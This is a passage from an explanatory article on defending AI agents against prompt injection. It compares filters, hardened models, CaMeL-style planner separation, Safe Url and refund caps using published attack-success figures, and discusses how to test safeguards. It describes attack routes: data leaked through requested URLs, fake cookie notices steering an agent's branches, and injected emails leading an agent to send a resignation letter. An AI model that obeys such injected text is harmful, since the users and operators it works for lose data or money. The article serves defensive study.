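When a model is updated, attackers have to start again, but they can reuse strategies that worked on an older model. Kurakin and colleagues built a collection of successful strategies by attacking an older Gemini model, then used it against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A weaker attacker succeeded in 27% of scenarios with the collection and 9% without it. The collection made almost no difference for the strongest attacker, probably because that attacker could find the same strategies on its own. Frequent updates may therefore slow less capable attackers but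 have little effect on the most capable ones.

### Do filters hold up better than hardening?

In Nasr and colleagues' main results, the one defence that stands out is a filter, which could suggest that filters are the better choice against a persistent attacker. The researchers advise against comparing these rates, but their detailed results include one set of tests in which the underlying model, tasks and attack method were the same. Meta SecAlign is a hardened version of Llama 3.3 70B, and they also tested the original Llama with each filter:

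| Set-up | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with no defence | 57% | 100% | 14 |
| Hardened Llama (Meta SecAlign) | 73% | 96% | 37 |
| Llama with PromptGuard | 58% | 99% | 22 |
| Llama with Protect AI | 29% | 94% | 22 |
| Llama with Model Armor | 51% | 82% | 22 |
| Llama with PIGuard | 31% | 61% | 45 |
| Hardened Llama with PIGuard | 38% | 64% | 93 |

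Some filters stopped more attacks than hardening, and one stopped fewer. PIGuard stopped the most, but the agent using it completed only 31% of its ordinary tasks, down from 57%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks by accident. Hardening barely reduced how often the attacker eventually succeeded, but it more than doubled the number of tries needed and did not harm ordinary work.

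The comparison also leaves out the best filters and the best hardened models. Apart from Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public, the filters were small classifiers, much simpler than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The hardened models had not trained against an attacker that kept adapting during training, unlike OpenAI's, which trained against GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues say that, in earlier research on image classifiers, only training against such an attacker gave meaningful robustness.

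Other evidence favours filters under particular conditions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences for secrets stored in a model's context against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary software that checked each response before the user saw it succeeded, leaking no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This task suits a filter unusually well because the operator knows in advance which secrets to look for, whereas no operator can list every harmful answer or every action a user would object to. Even with no leaks in 15,000 attacks, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.02% per attack, which would matter if an attacker could make tens of thousands more attempts.

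Anthropic has published results for its browser agent with and without extra safeguards. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The improved safeguards lowered the rate by more than the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, which lowered it from 13.8% to 8.0% for the model alone. But the attacker in this test combined techniques already known to work, so it may have had little chance to discover new ones suited to the improved safeguards.

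Safeguards also tend to look better when the attacker has fewer tries. VentureBeat reports that, for Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. If tries were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them at the lower rate would still have an almost 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 did better than that when it operated a computer, with 43% of attacks still failing after 200 attempts.

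The software around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed, even when the weights are identical. Jain and colleagues organised a competition in which 20 teams each wrote defensive software for the same small open-weight model. Attackers won 5.7% of contests against the best team and 32.2% against the worst. The more secure entries were not noticeably worse at handling harmless requests. But the teams could combine prompts, checks and other measures as they liked, so the result does not show how much filters contributed.

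None of this evidence shows that filters generally work better than hardening. Showing that would require testing a strong filter and a strongly hardened model against the same attacker, with the same number of tries and the same share of harmless requests blocked. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using several kinds of defence rather than relying on hardening alone.

The last row of the table shows one reason to combine them. Adding PIGuard to the hardened Llama did not make attacks fail more often than adding it to the original, but the median successful attack took 93 tries instead of 45. That makes little difference in a laboratory, where failed tries carry no penalty, but on a service that bans attackers, they would lose about twice as many accounts.

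## Which lessons from protecting people still apply?

Persistent attackers eventually get past most safeguards, so it matters what they can do afterward. Companies have long had the same problem with staff who deal with the public, and in March 2026 OpenAI argued for treating AI agents in much the same way. Its example is a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie or make threats, and the worker will sometimes give in. The company gives the worker rules, but its software also caps the refund each customer can get, which limits the loss from a successful lie. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation and build those.

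Part of the argument is that filters struggle with the most sophisticated prompt injections. Recognising a plausible but false request is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the facts it would need to check the request.

### Is prompt injection social engineering?

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, emphasises defences that people have and models lack. If a customer slips a request for the contents of the cash drawer into an order, a drive-through worker will refuse. The essay attributes this refusal to instincts about risk, social learning about whom to trust, and institutional procedures such as approvals and escalation to a manager. People also tend to pause when something feels wrong, but the essay argues that models lack this urge and are overconfident and too eager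 to please.

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to this comparison. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Users can learn to spot scams, but only the developer can fix the model, so the article says the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. The article was not responding to the later argument about refund limits.

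Some of these claims are about why a defender gets fooled, and others are about how to limit the damage. Either kind can be right even if the other is wrong.

The Decoder has a good case about the cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data inside a model as an open research problem that still needs a precise definition. Ordinary computers once had a similar weakness because they keep programs and data in the same memory, but operating systems now mark some areas of memory as data that cannot run as a program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models and concludes that agents need enforcement outside the model.

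But the fact that people and models fail for different reasons only rules out remedies that address those reasons. Teaching employees about time pressure won't help a model, but a refund cap limits the loss even if nobody knows why the agent believed the customer. If the model's weakness is architectural and permanent, the case for a cap is stronger. The contrast with users, who can supposedly be trained, is also weaker than it sounds, because phishing training achieved little in the larger trials.

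The worry about responsibility is more justified. In December, OpenAI advised users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. This leaves part of the defence to people who may approve requests without reading them, whereas a refund cap leaves responsibility with the company that runs the agent.

Claude Opus 5's browser agent withstood every attack in one test, while most of the staff in San Diego fell for at least one simulated phishing email. Those tests are too different to prove that the model is harder to fool, but they make it hard to now defend Schneier and Raghavan's general claim that models are far more gullible than people. Developers can also make agents pause, at least for known attacks. After OpenAI's update, the Atlas agent stopped at the injected email that had led it to send a resignation letter, and asked the user what to do.

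People's instincts fail too. The essay describes a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. Of the human defences it lists, institutional procedures are the easiest to copy, because they don't depend on how the worker thinks. Schneier and Raghavan suggest training a drive-through agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass anything else to a manager. They think an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure, and this one would give up being smart.

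### What a deceived agent can do

So the lesson with the strongest case for applying to AI is to limit the defender's powers. In an article that the Berkman Klein Center summarises, Schneier and coauthors divide an attack into seven steps, starting with the injection. They advise developers to assume that the injection will succeed and to block the later steps, for instance by restricting the actions an agent may take.

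OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to decide where to put limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message to an outsider. The attacker needs both, so an assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything out has no sink for stolen data. If it can also send messages or files, it needs a check somewhere between the source and the sink.

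The simplest measure is to remove the channels through which an attacker could extract data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. An injection can still mislead the model, but the model has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and few would want to lose so many features.

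Limits designed for employees may need adjusting for agents. Suppose a company caps refunds at $50 per customer, and a fraudster with 1,000 customer accounts finds a story that fools its agent. Since every copy of the agent has the same weakness, the story may work 1,000 times and cost the company $50,000. Human employees would probably start talking to each other about the unusual run of refunds. With agents, the company needs a second cap on total daily refunds, enforced by software that tracks refunds across all the copies.

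### Safe Url and phishing-resistant login

A web address can carry information as well as a destination, because the website that receives a request normally records the full address. An attacker can therefore try to get an agent to request an address that contains the user's private data. This can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check that the company calls Safe Url:

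1. A crawler explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets.
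4. If it isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but found it inadequate. Many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route a request through one of them. A strict list would also raise many false alarms, and people would learn to click through the warnings.

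Safe Url aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it requests. It does not make the page's content trustworthy. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a researcher who reported the underlying leak to OpenAI in 2023 calls the check a significant improvement, but adds that small amounts of information can still leak because an attacker may learn something from which public pages the agent opens. He also points out that a check protects only the products whose developers use it. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

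The closest equivalent for people is phishing-resistant login, for example with a passkey. A passkey is a secret key on the user's device that works only for the website where the user created it. When a site asks for a login, the browser checks the site's address against the one stored with the key. A fake site has a different address, so the browser won't use the key, even if the user is convinced the site is real.

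Both measures replace a judgement about trustworthiness with an exact comparison, which a clever story can't influence. The passkey comparison is more reliable because the browser checks for the one correct address, whereas Safe Url relies on public addresses being harmless. When there is no match, a passkey login fails, but Safe Url may ask the user for approval, and approval fatigue can then undo the protection. Each measure also protects against only one route to harm, so an employee with a passkey can still pay a false invoice, and an agent with Safe Url can still delete the wrong file.

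### Separating the planner from the reader

A more ambitious approach keeps untrusted text away from the decision about what to do. The best-known design is CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which develops an idea of Willison's. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planner model sees only the user's request and writes a program, while a second model reads the untrusted material but can't change the program.

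Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The planner writes a program with three steps: open the file, find the payee and amount, and send the payment. The reader model fills in the payee and amount. If the file also contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent doesn't send the email, because the program has no step for it.

The separation fixes which actions run and in what order, but not the values they use, so an attacker who can edit the bill can still change the account number. CaMeL therefore adds rules about which data may flow into which action.

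Companies divide work between employees for similar reasons. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also approve the payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) is named after that practice. CaMeL divides work more strictly than most offices do, since its planner never sees the invoice.

#### What the separation costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on three groups of tasks from AgentDojo, using two attacks. One was the fixed text that comes with AgentDojo. In the other, a language model revised each injection over six rounds, with only the injection's success rate as feedback. *AutoDojo* also tested most of the defences on *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 open-ended tasks.

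The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini. Progent limits which tools the agent may use. DRIFT makes a plan first and uses a model to check later departures from it. ROPE tracks where values came from and allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, in an action only if it traces back to the user. The attack figures are the share of test cases in which the injection worked.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack |
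|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The loss depends on the model. CaMeL kept about two thirds of the agent's usefulness with GPT-5.4-mini, but less than half with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

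On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in their main results. It also let through no attacks, but an agent that did nothing would get the same result. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan, often because of a helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL, however, writes its whole program before reading anything. This weakness is less visible on AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks need such replanning.

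Later designs are meant to recover the lost usefulness. ROPE did best in the table, and on AgentDyn the adaptive attack succeeded against it in only 2.9% of cases. ROPE reduced usefulness more with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 25.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with the defence and 36.7% without it. *ROPE* (2026) shares several authors with *AutoDojo*, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

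*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) starts with only the user's request as trusted information and adds to it during the task. Each time the agent reads something, a small language model divides the text into pieces and adds only those the task needs, such as a verification code. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 4.4%, and usefulness rose by 10 percentage points.

That is a better balance than CaMeL's, but it gives up CaMeL's guarantee. A model that reads untrusted text again decides what to let in, and an attacker could try to disguise an injection as part of the task. Ma and colleagues found that their adaptive attacker generally did better against defences with a learned component of this kind. Against DRIFT, it succeeded more than twice as often as the fixed attack on all five models.

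Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner can't know in advance what will appear. Their planner writes branches for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie notice and one without. They report that the agent keeps up to 57% of its performance, but they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The first attempt solved 28% of the same 109 tasks.

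Attackers can also exploit the branches. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement can lead the reader model to choose the branch for dismissing notices, and the agent then clicks through to the attacker's site. The attacker still can't add a new action, so the damage depends on what the plan already allowed.

### What phishing trials teach about testing

The lessons from research on people about how to measure protection apply to AI safeguards with little change, because they don't depend on how the defender works.

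**Tests of AI safeguards should include an untreated control**, as the San Diego trial did. With no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases. A company that tested the PIGuard filter on that model would record no successful attacks and might credit the filter. Comparison with the control shows that the filter had almost no successful attacks to prevent, and that it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.2% to 47.4%.

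The control also weakens the case for using CaMeL on Haiku. CaMeL reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by 52 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 1.8% to 0.5% on Haiku, where it also lowered usefulness by 30 points. An operator might still want it on Haiku for the most dangerous actions, where even rare failures matter and a stronger attacker might succeed more often than this one did.

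**Lures should still vary in difficulty.** How easily an attack works on an agent depends heavily on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content. The request may specify everything, as when the user gives a new address to put on file. It may name the action but leave the details to a document, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill. Or it may leave the action open, as when the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list.

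With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests, 31.1% of those with open details and 54.2% of those with open actions. The overall rate of 28.0% depends on the mix, and only 24 of the 389 cases had open actions. If half of them did, and the others kept their proportions, the overall rate would be:

0.5 × 54.2% + 0.5 × 26.3% ≈ 40%

The 26.3% figure is the average over the other two types. Even with the same filter and model, an operator whose customers delegate freely should expect worse protection than the published average suggests. The estimate is rough because 24 cases is a small sample and the researchers sorted the tasks by hand. Tests of ROPE, Progent and DRIFT on AgentDojo showed no such pattern, with attack success at or below 11% for every type of request.

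**Tests that reuse known attacks can be misleading.** Employees who have seen last month's simulated email may recognise it without being any better at spotting a new one. Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models were trained on widely used attack templates, including the one in AgentDojo. A low score on that template, such as Haiku's 0.3%, may therefore reflect little more than familiarity with it.

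Testing with reused attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. In the table, PIGuard looks safer than DRIFT and Progent against the fixed attack but far worse than both against the adaptive one. A buyer who saw only the results for the fixed attack could choose the defence that is weakest of the three against the adaptive attack.

Adaptive tests don't lower every score, though. ROPE's and CaMeL's results barely changed, because rewording an injection doesn't change where a value came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for one defence that acts outside the model, with attacks succeeding 4.2% of the time before they were adapted and 2.6% afterwards. That result is preliminary and comes from very few runs, and the study did not include CaMeL.

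A safeguard evaluation that followed all this advice would report attack success and ordinary usefulness for each type of task, both with and without the safeguard. It would report attack success for both fixed and adaptive attacks. Many published evaluations give a single attack success rate.

### Do several layers help?

Companies protect people with several layers, such as a mail gateway, a warning, training and a second signature on large payments. How much a second layer adds depends on what it does with the attacks that the first one misses:

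share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of all attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, and 1% of attacks get through. If the same features fool both, the second might miss 80% of what gets past the first, and 8% get through. Testing each layer separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

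Foerster and colleagues tested such overlap directly. To protect their screen-reading agent from fake buttons and notices, they added a check of the page's underlying code and, separately, a second model that had to agree with the first. The code check caught the fake cookie notice in one type of banner but not in another. The second model struggled to catch fake notices without blocking harmless pages. A different attack, which altered an advertisement's pixels, got past the second model even at a setting that allowed many false alarms. With the second model added, the agent used 6.6 times as many tokens as an undefended one, compared with 1.9 times for the planner and reader alone.

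These layers failed together because all of them relied on material that the attacker could alter. Layers that protect people can fail in the same way. The restaurant managers who believed the false police officer had instincts, social norms and company procedures to protect them, but one claim of authority overcame all three. Requiring a second manager's signature adds little protection if that manager hears only the fraudster's story.

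Overlap between the layers' weaknesses matters more when an attacker adapts, because the attacker looks for inputs that every layer misses. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates can therefore underestimate how often the whole system fails, so testers should attack the complete system.

A safeguard is more likely to help if it depends on something the attacker can't influence. An email that fools both a hardened model and a filter can't change whether a web address is in OpenAI's index, or the cap on daily refunds. But safeguards that look independent may share a last step. Safe Url may ask the user to decide when it finds no match, and the Atlas agent also asks the user when it detects a suspicious instruction. If that user approves everything, both safeguards fail, so a test of the whole system has to include people approving requests during their ordinary work.
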